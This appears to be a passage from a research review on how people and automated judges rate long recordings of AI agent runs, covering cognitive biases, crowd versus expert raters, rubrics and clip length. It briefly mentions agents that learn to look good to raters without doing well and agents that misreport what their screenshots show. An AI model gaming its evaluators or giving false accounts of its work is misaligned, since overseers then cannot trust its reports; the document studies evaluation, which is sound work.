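The same experiment gives some support to the idea that people are more likely to accept a result when the reasoning behind it seems good. When people rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. But they may have rated the reasoning as helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

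Elsewhere, showing an AI's reasoning has had a small effect. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with the AI in 88.7% of decisions when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw an extensive version. When participants had relevant information that the AI lacked, showing the reasoning raised agreement from 77.3% to 81.7%. A brief version had about the same effect as a long one, which suggests that people responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its detail.

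Automated judges can make the opposite error and reject correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to audit restaurant recommendations, using accounts of how an assistant had reached them. The models caught nearly every error however detailed the account was, because they always saw a review that exposed it. But more detail led some models to reject more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model rejected 58% of them when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one, while two of the five barely changed. Findings about how people respond to long logs therefore can't be assumed to apply to the models that replace them, or vice versa.

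### The worst moment and the last one

A rater also has to combine the many moments of a long recording into a single verdict. According to the *peak-end rule* from psychology, people judge an extended experience largely by its most intense moment and its final moment.

The classic demonstration is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993). Thirty-two male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. The preference came mainly from students who felt a clear improvement at the end. The 11 who felt little or none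 split six to five in favor of the short trial.

The peak-end rule can also apply to people who observe an experience or read a record of it, which is closer to rating agents than enduring cold water is. In an experiment described by Kahneman and colleagues, Varey and Kahneman showed people a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. The peak and final ratings together explained 94% of the variation in people's overall judgments. People judged a series of 2, 5, 8 and 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5 and 8 alone. In a study of colonoscopies, the doctor and nurse in the room also judged a patient's total discomfort mainly by its worst and final moments.

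None of the agent studies described so far tested whether the peak-end rule applies to agent recordings, so applying it to them is an inference. The rule concerns how pleasant or unpleasant something was, while a rater has to decide whether something was done correctly. When raters judge the outcome, the end of a run often deserves extra weight because it shows the final state. Bias is more plausible when they judge the process or give scores on a scale. An agent that blunders for 40 steps and finishes with a tidy correction might get a better process score than one that makes the same blunders and stops. Researchers could test this by adding a harmless, orderly ending to half of a set of recordings and checking whether process scores rise. The ending could be a few steps in which the agent reopens and displays its finished work.

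### How long the trouble lasted

*Duration neglect* is the tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students short, plotless film clips, some pleasant and some disturbing. For each clip, each student saw either a short version or one about three times as long. On a 100-point scale of overall pleasure, the pleasant clips averaged 49.7 when they lasted about 37 seconds and 52.9 when they lasted about 111 seconds. In a second experiment, 96 students ranked the clips, and length mattered even less to those who ranked them from memory.

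Not knowing how long an experience lasted doesn't fully explain why people neglect its duration. In the cold-water experiment, people on average judged correctly which trial had lasted longer, but this had little bearing on which one they chose.

If raters judge agent runs the same way, they may penalize an agent that repeats a useless click five times about as heavily as one that repeats it 50 times. This too is only an inference, and it might not carry over from the film clips. Those were chosen so that little changed from start to finish, whereas a rater waiting for an agent to make progress may notice that it has been stuck for ten minutes. The effect would also be harmless when the only question is whether the agent completed the task. Where efficiency matters, counting steps and repetitions automatically from the log and scoring them separately is safer than relying on an overall rating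 to reflect them.

### What came last in the recording

*Recency* is the tendency for the latest information to have more influence, often because people remember it best. In 1962, Bennet Murdock read people lists of 10 to 40 words and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They remembered the last few words best. In the nearest classic result for video, Aldridge and colleagues reported in 1995 that viewers' ratings of picture quality in short television clips depended more on faults near the end than near the beginning.

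Recency and the peak-end rule can produce the same rating, but they have different causes. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier study in which pairs of strangers talked over several sessions. People's feelings during the last session matched their overall view of the relationship only if they believed the relationship was over. The last session was just as recent for those who expected to meet again, so the match depended on the session being an ending and not on recency alone.

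A recency effect in ratings of long agent recordings is again only an inference. It should be weakest when raters work from a searchable log and strongest when they watch a long video once and score it as soon as it ends. If the effect comes from forgetting, letting raters take notes while watching or replay earlier parts should reduce it, but notes may not help much if raters give the ending extra weight because it is the ending.

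### The run before this one

*Anchoring* is a bias in estimates toward a starting value. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The participants then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who got 10 and 45 among those who got 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

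A rater who has just given one run 9 out of 10 might start from that number when scoring the next. The previous run could also have the opposite effect, if a mediocre run looks good after a disastrous one. The agent studies covered here don't test for either effect, so it isn't safe to assume one or the other.

Some evidence suggests that earlier items affect later ones in other ways. In the Python experiment, people found more silent defects straight after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between, though the numbers were small. That looks like a temporary change in alertness, not anchoring on a score. By contrast, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, unless participants learned the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Raters who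 work through a batch of runs without feedback may likewise fail to learn that an agent is unreliable.

Order effects are easy to control. If every rater sees the runs in the same sequence, a run that follows a very bad one gets the same distorted score from everyone, and adding more raters won't correct it. If each rater sees the runs in a different random order, the distortion varies from one rater to the next and mostly averages out. Shuffling doesn't average out the effect of a run's ending, because everyone who watches the run sees the same ending.

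## Crowdworkers, experts and the effect of training

To reduce these errors, researchers can try hiring better-qualified raters or training the ones they have, but either helps only if it supplies something the current raters lack. The word "expert" covers at least three abilities, and each should prevent different mistakes.

### Three kinds of expertise

*Task skill* is the ability to do the agent's task yourself. It helps when the evidence is in the recording but a layperson wouldn't understand it, as with the nightly prices in the Fort Lauderdale trip. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that people caught rose with their proficiency, from 17% to 39% to 57%.

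*Knowledge of how agents fail* helps a rater decide where to look. Agents make some mistakes that competent people rarely make. The guidelines of Rosset and colleagues include examples of an agent reporting that no booking system is available when its own screenshots show a booking calendar, and of one stating a price that appears in none of its screenshots. A rater who expects such mistakes will compare the final answer with the screenshots instead of asking whether the steps look sensible. That should reduce false acceptances in particular.

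*Practice with the rating scheme* means familiarity with the researchers' definitions. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, an agent that stops before making a purchase is marked successful if the user never gave permission to buy, but failed if the user did. An experienced shopper or an AI researcher might not guess this rule. Practice should mainly reduce disagreement over borderline cases. It also raises measured accuracy when the reference labels follow the same rules.

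Most expert raters have more than one of these abilities, which makes it hard to interpret comparisons with crowdworkers. The six experts who worked for Lù and colleagues, for example, knew both the tasks and the agents from their own research. If such experts outperform crowdworkers, the reason could be an ability that takes years to acquire or one that crowdworkers could learn from an hour of instruction.

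### Laypeople and surgeons rating the same videos

None of the agent studies discussed so far had crowdworkers and experts judge the same runs. The best substitute evidence comes from surgery, where experts' time is expensive and researchers have often tested whether laypeople can rate videos of operations in their place.

Of 32 studies up to April 2021, most found a moderate to very strong correlation between crowd and expert ratings, with Pearson coefficients between 0.7 and 0.95. Six found a doubtful correlation or none. Many of the studies used simple exercises. In *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (2016), for example, 203 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and six faculty surgeons rated 21 clips of interns moving pegs, cutting and tying knots.

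*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) was a harder test. It used 45 videos of 15 surgeons, each performing three parts of a simulated operation to remove the prostate. Five of the surgeons were novices, five were experienced with surgical robots but not with this operation, and five were experienced in the operation itself. The raters watched the first five minutes of each video and scored five aspects of technique from 1 to 5, for a total between 5 and 25.

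The crowd was 149 unpaid volunteers from a Danish patient association, with a median age of 65. Each rated ten videos after reading an explanation of the scale. Two surgeons who had performed the operation more than 100 times rated all 45 videos. Inter-rater reliability, where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.29 for the volunteers and 0.61 for the surgeons. An individual volunteer's score differed from the surgeons' average by nearly six points.

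Averaging many ratings should remove much of that noise. If 0.29 describes a single volunteer, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of n raters gives

reliability of the average = n × 0.29 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.29)

Averaging the ratings of about 33 volunteers per video gives a reliability of 0.93, provided that their errors are independent. But a reliable average can still measure the wrong thing, such as how smooth the movements look to someone who doesn't know what the surgeon is trying to do.

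| Part of the operation | Novices | Experienced with robots only | Experienced in this operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating the bladder neck | 17.4 | 16.5 | 18.2 |
| Separating the nerve bundles | 14.1 | 14.9 | 17.0 |
| Joining the bladder to the urethra | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| Average of the three | 15.8 | 16.1 | 17.2 |

These are the volunteers' average scores. Only one of the nine comparisons between groups was statistically significant, and Olsen and colleagues concluded that the crowd couldn't tell skill levels apart. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because each group had only five surgeons and the researchers tested the volunteers' scores one part at a time. They tested the expert raters' scores as totals for all three parts, which contain less noise. Averaged over the whole operation (last row), the volunteers' scores put the groups in the right order, though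 the differences are small. The expert raters didn't separate every group either, since they could distinguish novices from surgeons experienced in the operation but not from the middle group.

After each video, the volunteers also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them, and these answers are harder to explain away. They said yes for 49% of the novices' videos and 52% of the videos in each of the other two groups.

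The comparison also mixes knowledge of surgery with practice using the scale. The expert raters had practiced on other videos and discussed their scores until they agreed on a standard, while the volunteers had no practice round, so some of the experts' higher reliability could come from that practice. A general medical background didn't help. The 25 volunteers with some healthcare education, mostly care workers and nurses, were slightly further from the surgeons' scores than the other volunteers were (6.3 points compared with 5.7).

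### Why similar performers are hard to separate

In *Evaluating the evaluators*, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025) tested raters who had practice with a scale but weren't surgeons. They sent 70 videos of real robotic operations from 48 surgeons to C-SATS, a company that trains non-expert medical personnel to score such videos. The raters gave senior trainees and practicing surgeons nearly the same average scores, 20.21 and 20.25 points for gallbladder removal and 20.45 and 20.46 for hernia repair.

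The company reported an inter-rater reliability above 0.9 but could not disclose the data behind it. If the figure is right, its raters agreed very well and still gave trainees and practicing surgeons the same scores. The trainees may have been nearly as skilled despite having less experience, since both groups took about the same time to operate. No surgeons rated the videos, so it is unclear whether an expert would have seen a difference. Across all the surgeons, scores did rise with the number of similar operations they had performed, with correlations of 0.65 for gallbladder removal and 0.54 for hernia repair. Among trainees the correlations were 0.39 and 0.22, too weak to distinguish from chance in such small groups.

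Part of the explanation is mathematical. A correlation depends on how much the performers differ as well as on how good the raters are. Suppose a crowd's average score equals a surgeon's true skill plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If s is the standard deviation of skill among the surgeons, then

correlation between score and skill = s / √(s² + 2²)

The correlation is 0.89 when s is 4 and 0.45 when s is 1, although the raters are equally accurate in both cases. Olsen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies looked better partly because they compared beginners with experts on basic exercises, where the differences were unrealistically large.

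Crowd ratings of agents should have the same weakness. They can place humans far above random behavior and still be little use for choosing between two versions of the same agent, which is the choice developers usually face. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* describes a Minecraft competition in which 65 crowdworkers compared videos in pairs and the organizers converted their choices into scores. Two skilled human players averaged 2.43 and 2.17, and an agent that acted at random averaged −1.35. The entries in fourth and fifth place scored −0.15 and −0.16.

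Weak correlations sometimes come from the rating scale. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, more than 30 crowdworkers and two experts scored each of 64 clips from eight operations on the esophagus, using a general scale for keyhole surgery. The researchers had predicted how the scores would relate to the team's experience, blood loss, operating time and a more specialized assessment of the full video. Fewer than 75% of the predicted relationships appeared in either group's scores. Eight operations are too few to estimate such correlations well, but the experts' similar results are a reason not to blame every weak correlation on lay raters.

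### How far surgery resembles an agent's run

The surgical raters judged technique, so their results apply most directly to judgments about process in unfamiliar work, such as a layperson's verdict on how well an agent repaired a program. Outcomes of everyday tasks should be easier to judge, because most adults know what counts as ordering the right shoes.

In other respects, agents are harder to judge than surgeons. An agent often ends its run with a confident written claim of success, which a surgical video doesn't include. The evidence against an agent may be spread over an hour of reading, while the surgical clips lasted ten minutes at most. And agents, unlike surgeons, can be trained on laypeople's ratings, so they may learn to look good without doing well, as the robot hand did.

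### How often experts are wrong

The expert judgments that comparisons treat as correct may sometimes be wrong. Rosset and colleagues re-checked 30 accepted runs from *AgentRewardBench* and judged eight to be failures. An expert annotator reviewed the actions, reasoning and screenshots, and the sample included only runs that the agents had finished within the step limit.

Rosset and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 27%, by which they mean the share of accepted runs that had failed (8 of 30). The term usually means the share of failed runs that raters accept, which can be very different. If the 30 accepted runs had come from a set of 100 and all 70 rejections were correct, the raters would have accepted 8 of 78 failed runs, or about 10%. The 27% figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 30 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 44%.

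The new annotator followed Rosset and colleagues' stricter guidelines, so some of the eight runs may have failed only under those rules. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that the original experts were careless. One published example looks more like an oversight, though. The task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened one whose picture was a phone screenshot. Researchers who study web agents know the difference, so more task skill would not have helped. A second reader might have caught the mistake, but most of Lù and colleagues' labels each depend on one expert.

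The two surgeons in Olsen and colleagues' study also differed from each other. One tended to score videos several points lower, which would have mattered a great deal if a trainee had needed a minimum score to pass.

Extra raters help most when someone also reviews the cases on which they agree. For *OSReward*, three annotators label every run and a further review settles their disagreements. But if each rater has a 70% chance of wrongly accepting a misleading run, all three will accept it about 34% of the time, and a review of disagreements will then miss it. Zhang and colleagues re-examined every run they kept, including those on which the students had agreed, so they could catch shared mistakes.

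### Selecting raters

Entry tests are the cheapest form of quality control. The Minecraft organizers screened workers using their record of accepted work and a quiz about the game. The record mainly shows that a worker satisfied earlier employers, who may not have been able to check the answers either. The quiz measures task skill, which is more relevant, but someone who knows how to build a Minecraft house can still overlook a missing wall in a video. The organizers didn't compare the workers' choices with experts' choices, so the tests' effect on accuracy is unknown.

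*Known-answer items* are runs with a verified verdict that researchers mix into the work without telling the raters which ones they are. They measure the ability that researchers actually need, but a few items give little information about one person's accuracy. The table shows how often raters of different accuracy would pass a test that requires 80% correct answers, if all the items were equally hard.

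| Rater's true accuracy | Passes with 10 items | Passes with 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

A ten-item screening test excludes nearly everyone who guesses, but more than a third of raters who are wrong 30% of the time still pass. If the items include subtle failures as well as obvious ones, screening should improve accuracy, and agreement between raters will usually rise as accuracy does. If the items also include successful runs, the test gives separate estimates of false acceptances and false rejections.

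The Minecraft organizers required workers to give a *written justification* for each choice. They read the justifications by hand and discarded 417 answers with duplicated or irrelevant text. They found that this helped substantially in removing poor answers and recommended it for later competitions. Careless answers are close to random, so removing them should raise both agreement and accuracy. The check does not catch a worker who watches closely and writes a sensible explanation but is wrong.

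### Crowdworkers who ask an AI

Justifications are also less useful now that workers can ask an AI model to write them. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The practice was therefore common as soon as good chatbots became available, but the figure isn't a current estimate for people who rate recordings, because the task was writing and models have improved greatly since then. AI use would be harder to detect in a pass-or-fail verdict than in a summary, because a verdict contains no text whose style could reveal it.

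If many workers consult similar models, their agreement will probably rise because they will share the models' mistakes. Their accuracy could rise if a good model helps workers who don't understand the task, or fall if a poor one leads attentive workers to change correct verdicts. Known-answer items can measure the combined accuracy of worker and model, but a worker who forwards every run to a capable model may pass them easily.

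Raters who secretly use a model to produce their labels do particular damage when researchers use those labels to test automated judges. An automated judge will look accurate if it agrees with labels from a similar model, and the researchers will believe they have compared it with people. Paying more for supervised raters reduces this risk. Asking for evidence that only close viewing would supply also helps, although this becomes less effective as models get better at reading screenshots and video.

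### Calibration, rubrics and feedback

A *calibration round* gives raters practice on runs with known or discussed answers. Rosset and colleagues' contractors practiced on ten runs before they judged the real ones. Afterwards, pairs agreed on the outcome of 79.6% of the runs (kappa 0.57) and on a yes-or-no process judgment for 72.8% (kappa 0.45). Ten examples were therefore not enough to produce close agreement, especially about process. There is no figure from before the practice, so it is unclear how much it helped.

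Raters who compare their verdicts with carefully checked answers during training can learn both the rules and what they tend to miss. If they only discuss their verdicts until everyone agrees, as the surgeons in Olsen and colleagues' study did, agreement will rise even when the most persuasive person is wrong.

*Rubrics* divide a judgment into specific criteria. For *LPS-Bench*, a test of whether computer-use agents plan safely, two specialists judged 216 runs against safety criteria written for each case. They chose the same verdict (safe, unsafe or not completed) for 210 runs (97.2%). The criteria probably contributed to this agreement, and the specialists' experience may have too. It is also unclear how much of the agreement was due to chance without knowing how common each verdict was.

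A bad rubric can lead raters to agree on the wrong verdict. In an example from Rosset and colleagues' automated judge, the user wanted details of a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric, written by a language model, also required a ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The agent failed with 5 of 9 points, but passed with 5 of 6 once these *phantom criteria* were removed. Human raters who applied the first rubric carefully would also have failed the run, and their kappa would have been high even though the verdict was wrong. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics alone produced about half of their judge's improvement in agreement with human labels.

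Feedback on individual verdicts is the remedy most clearly aimed at accuracy, because it shows raters mistakes they didn't know they had made. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their earlier results. Everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice alone. Feedback also requires verified answers, which are scarce for the long runs that raters find hardest.

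### Teaching raters how a system will read their choices

Training can also bring raters' choices closer to the assumptions built into a learning system. A system that learns from people's comparisons of two clips needs a *preference model*, a rule for how their choices follow from what they value. The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made for their simulated robots, is that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the total reward earned during the clip. Another possibility is that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, the amount by which the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

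The two rules can favor different clips. Take a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. If the destination is six moves away, the best possible total is 44. In clip A, the vehicle drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. In clip B, it drives three moves toward the destination. When chance plays no part in the game,

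regret = best total at the start − (points earned in the clip + best total still available at the end)

| Clip | Partial return | Best total still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong direction, one coin | −2 | 41 | 5 |
| B: right direction, no coin | −3 | 47 | 0 |

A person who judges by partial return prefers A, and one who judges by regret prefers B. If the system assumes the wrong rule, it will misinterpret a sensible choice.

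*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could learn to follow either rule. Participants were taught a similar delivery game, including its point values. Ten people then learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret and ten learned neither. Each person compared 50 pairs of clips. Both trained groups followed their rule significantly more closely than the untrained group. However, the statistical tests compared individual choices, and with only ten people per group, they may overstate how certain the result is.

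Following the rule didn't always help the system learn. The system behaved well more often when it learned from people trained on regret than when it learned from untrained people. It behaved comparatively poorly when it learned from people trained on partial return, even though these people had learned their rule.

In a follow-up, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game. The partial-return training carried over, but the regret training had no measurable effect on how closely people followed the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people out, and that group did report more trouble focusing. Untrained people also already followed the regret rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. In the new game, the system learned better from the judgments of both trained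 groups than from those of the untrained group.

Changing the question was much easier but had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices significantly toward partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly shift them toward regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule shifted people toward regret instead, so researchers can't assume that a new wording will work as intended.

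This kind of training makes people's choices easier for a system to interpret, which is different from improving agreement or accuracy as measured with reference labels. The participants knew what everything in the game was worth and saw short paths on a simple map, so the study doesn't show that such training would help anyone notice a hidden error in a long agent run.

### Does training close the gap?

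The students in Zhang and colleagues' study had unusually thorough preparation, with a practice round of 100 runs. This training may well have helped, but in the main round pairs of students still named the same step only 40% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a calibration round does not guarantee dependable labels. It is weaker evidence of a gap between students and experts, because no group of experts did the same task from scratch. Two experts settled the students' disagreements, but reviewing proposed answers is easier than finding a root cause in a complete log. If experts working alone had agreed on 80% of the steps, that would have meant the students needed more expertise, whereas agreement on 45% would have meant the researchers needed a clearer question or better evidence.

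Brief training did little to help crowdworkers distinguish human from machine writing in a 2021 experiment by Elizabeth Clark and colleagues. The workers judged whether people or the language model GPT-3 had written short passages. Without training, they did no better than guessing. The researchers tried three quick forms of training, based on instructions, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons. The best raised accuracy to only about 55%, and the improvement was not significant across the three types of text. Judging an agent is a different task, but in both tasks raters can be tempted to rely on familiar signs of quality that a capable model also produces.

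A direct test would have untrained crowdworkers, trained crowdworkers and domain experts judge the same agent runs, with reference labels taken from the final state of the software rather than from other raters. Adding experts who had not been trained in the rating scheme would separate the effect of task knowledge from that of training. The runs would need to include agents of similar ability, since almost any group of raters can tell a skilled agent from one acting at random.

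## How long a clip should be

Raters have limited time, so researchers often show them a *clip*, a part of the recording, instead of the whole run. A short clip is quick to judge, and the verdict applies to a few specific actions. A long clip is more likely to show what the agent was trying to do and what happened as a result, but it takes longer to watch, and a negative verdict doesn't identify which of the many actions was to blame.

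### Clips of one to two seconds

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari video games. They chose these lengths based on how long raters took to answer. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, answer time rose roughly in line with clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in this range.

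They also found that comparing longer clips taught the system more per clip but less per frame of video. A rater who compares two ten-second clips gives one answer about 20 seconds of video. If the researchers cut the same video into one-second clips, they could get ten answers that together would contain more information than the single answer, even though each would contain less.

The shortest possible clip is a single frame, and the system performed much worse when it learned from frames than from clips. The researchers estimated that they would have needed significantly more comparisons of frames to match the results from clips. They ran this test only on the robot tasks, with a program giving the answers according to the true reward, so it shows that a single frame contains too little information even for a rater who makes no mistakes. It doesn't measure how well people judge single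 frames, but the researchers noticed that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context.

Because the clips left out context, the instructions told raters to judge only the events they saw and ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Raters were to treat a clip as bad if the agent died during it, but as average play if the agent had died just before it began. They also had to play each game for five minutes first, because it was often hard to tell from short clips what a game was about. Even so, the agent trained on people's choices never got past the first level of the game Q*bert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of it were confusing.

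Clips this short can work when good and bad actions look different almost at once. A rater can see within a second whether a robot is moving to the right as it should, but a web agent that enters the wrong travel date may look exactly like a successful one for the next 50 steps.

### Judging a path by where it leads

When a clip ends before the consequences arrive, raters can either ignore the consequences or guess at them. The partial-return model, described earlier, assumes that they count only the rewards earned during the clip. The regret model also takes account of the position in which the clip leaves the agent. Both models convert scores into the probability that a person chooses clip A over clip B:

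P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The score is the partial return in one model and the negative of the regret in the other.

Suppose an agent loses one point for every move until it reaches its goal. Two clips each start five moves from the goal and show two moves.

| Clip | Partial return | Best total at the start | Best total still available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
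| A: two moves toward the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| B: two moves away from it | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose A half the time, because the agent loses two points in both clips. The regret model predicts about 98%, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

The models can also favor opposite clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one clip ends with a car speeding toward a brick wall, just before it crashes, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model favors the first clip because nothing bad has happened in it yet.

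Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 choices by 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared short paths in a delivery game. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). These losses are roughly equivalent to giving a person's actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the advantage is small, and neither model explains most of the variation. In a separate analysis of pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the vehicle in a better position.

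These workers had played the game and knew what everything in it was worth. As Knox and colleagues acknowledge, the regret model assumes that people can recognize good decisions, which is less likely when they have little expertise. A layperson watching an agent edit a program may have no idea whether the edits are bringing it closer to its goal. A clip that stops before the result leaves out the part such raters can judge best.

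In a game without chance, the two models make the same predictions when the runs are complete and start from the same position, because nothing is left to guess. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compared whole runs for a similar reason, though they simulated the human preferences. They note that comparing whole runs makes it harder for the learning system to work out which actions deserved credit or blame. They did not use complete runs for their longest task, a 5,760-step simulation of insulin treatment.

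### What a viewing budget buys

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) expresses the trade-off mathematically. The paper presents a method for training agents directly on comparisons of clips. It assumes that a rater values a clip by adding the reward earned in it to a guess about how much the agent will earn afterwards. The guess can be wrong by up to ν points. Raters need to know less under this assumption than under the regret model, because they need a sense of how this agent will carry on but don't need to know the best possible play.

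If raters can watch N steps in total, they can compare N/(2L) pairs of clips that are L steps long. A budget of 1,000 steps is enough for 100 pairs of five-step clips but only ten pairs of 50-step clips. Assmus and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the agent's behavior is will be no larger than

[1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that each step gets relative to the one before. The part with the square root is sampling error, which rises with clip length because the budget covers fewer clips. The rest comes from misjudging the final state, and it falls with clip length because the final state comes later and counts for less.

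Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point and γ is 0.9, so a run is worth at most 10 points. Suppose also that the rater may misjudge the final state by up to 5 points and that δ is 5%.

| Clip length in steps | Maximum error, budget of 1,000 steps | Maximum error, budget of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

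The best clip length rises from about 20 steps to just over 30 with the larger allowance of viewing time, because researchers then already have enough clips and gain more by making each one longer.

Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a simulated running robot with six budgets and clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps. But a program supplied the preferences, casting 50 votes on every pair, and it estimated the future using the rewards the robot actually earned after the clip ended. A person who sees only the clip doesn't have that information, and few projects could pay for 50 human votes per pair.

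The formula also counts steps instead of minutes, so it leaves out the time raters need to understand each new situation. In the formula, raters guess no better after 50 steps than after one, though people would probably learn something about the agent along the way. Both omissions make short clips look better than they are. But the formula also leaves out lapses of attention, which may become more likely as clips get longer. To find the best length for human raters, researchers would need to give different groups the same total viewing time but clips of different lengths, then compare the groups' verdicts with reliable reference labels.

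The benefit of a longer clip also depends on the discount factor γ. A 25-step clip removes 92% of the error from misjudging the clip's final state when γ is 0.9, but only 21% when γ is 0.99. The higher γ is more realistic for a task like booking a trip, where nearly all the value lies in the final booking. A somewhat longer clip then helps very little unless it reaches the end of the run.

### One error in 145 steps

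In the failed runs collected by Zhang and colleagues, the median length is 145 steps, and the median distance from the root cause to the end is 48 steps. In a run with both of these values, the root cause is at step 97, and a random clip can miss it.

A 25-step clip can start at any of 121 points in this run, and 25 of those starting points give a clip that includes the error at step 97. A random clip therefore includes the error about 21% of the time. No 25-step clip can include both the error and the ending, because that would take at least 49 steps.

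Giving different clips to several raters helps only if the researcher combines their answers well. If five raters each see a random clip, there is a 69% chance that at least one clip includes the error at step 97, but only a 6% chance that three or more do. A majority vote would therefore nearly always pass the run, even if every rater who saw the error recognized it. Sending the run for full review whenever any rater objects would work better. Cutting the run into six consecutive clips would guarantee that someone sees the error, for about the same viewing time.

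Even a rater who sees the error can't tell from the clip whether it is the root cause. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, an error is the root cause only if the agent never repaired it, and the rater would need to see the rest of the run to know that.

In this example, a clip of the last 49 steps would include both the error and the ending. But a clip of that length would include the root cause in only about half of all runs in the collection. In 28.4% of all runs, more than 100 steps follow the root cause.

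Random clips are much better for spotting habits than for catching single events. If an agent has an independent 10% chance of doing something clumsy at each step, about 93% of 25-step clips will show it at least once.

### Clips chosen to be informative

Researchers can also select the moments that should reveal most about an agent. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects moments when the choice of action matters a lot, such as when a driver is about to reach the right highway exit and missing it would mean a long detour. In one version, it uses the agent's own estimates of each action's value and selects the moments with the largest gap between the best action and the second best.

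Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, suspected that these clips would be less useful for comparing two competent agents, which may do the same thing at the most important moments. Their alternative, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent through a game and checks at every step what the other would have done. When the agents disagree, the method lets the other agent play for a few steps, then returns the game to the point where they split. It selects the disagreements that lead to the most different results, according to both agents' estimates.

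In a test of both methods, 74 Mechanical Turk workers picked the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river, so guessing would be right half the time. There were three agents in total, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Each summary had five clips of ten steps, and workers could replay them as often as they liked.

Workers who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips had trouble identifying the better agent, even when one agent scored about twice as much as the other. Those who watched DISAGREEMENTS clips did significantly better on all three pairs of agents. The evidence for this difference was strong for the two pairs that included the best agent (p below 0.0001) and weaker for the pair that didn't (p = 0.018). The two agents in that last pair had close scores from only ten games each, so it isn't certain which was better.

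The DISAGREEMENTS clips also showed both agents together in the same situation, while the HIGHLIGHTS group watched a separate video of each agent. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the direct comparison rather than from better clip selection. Workers in the two groups were about equally confident, so poor accuracy again did not come with lower confidence.

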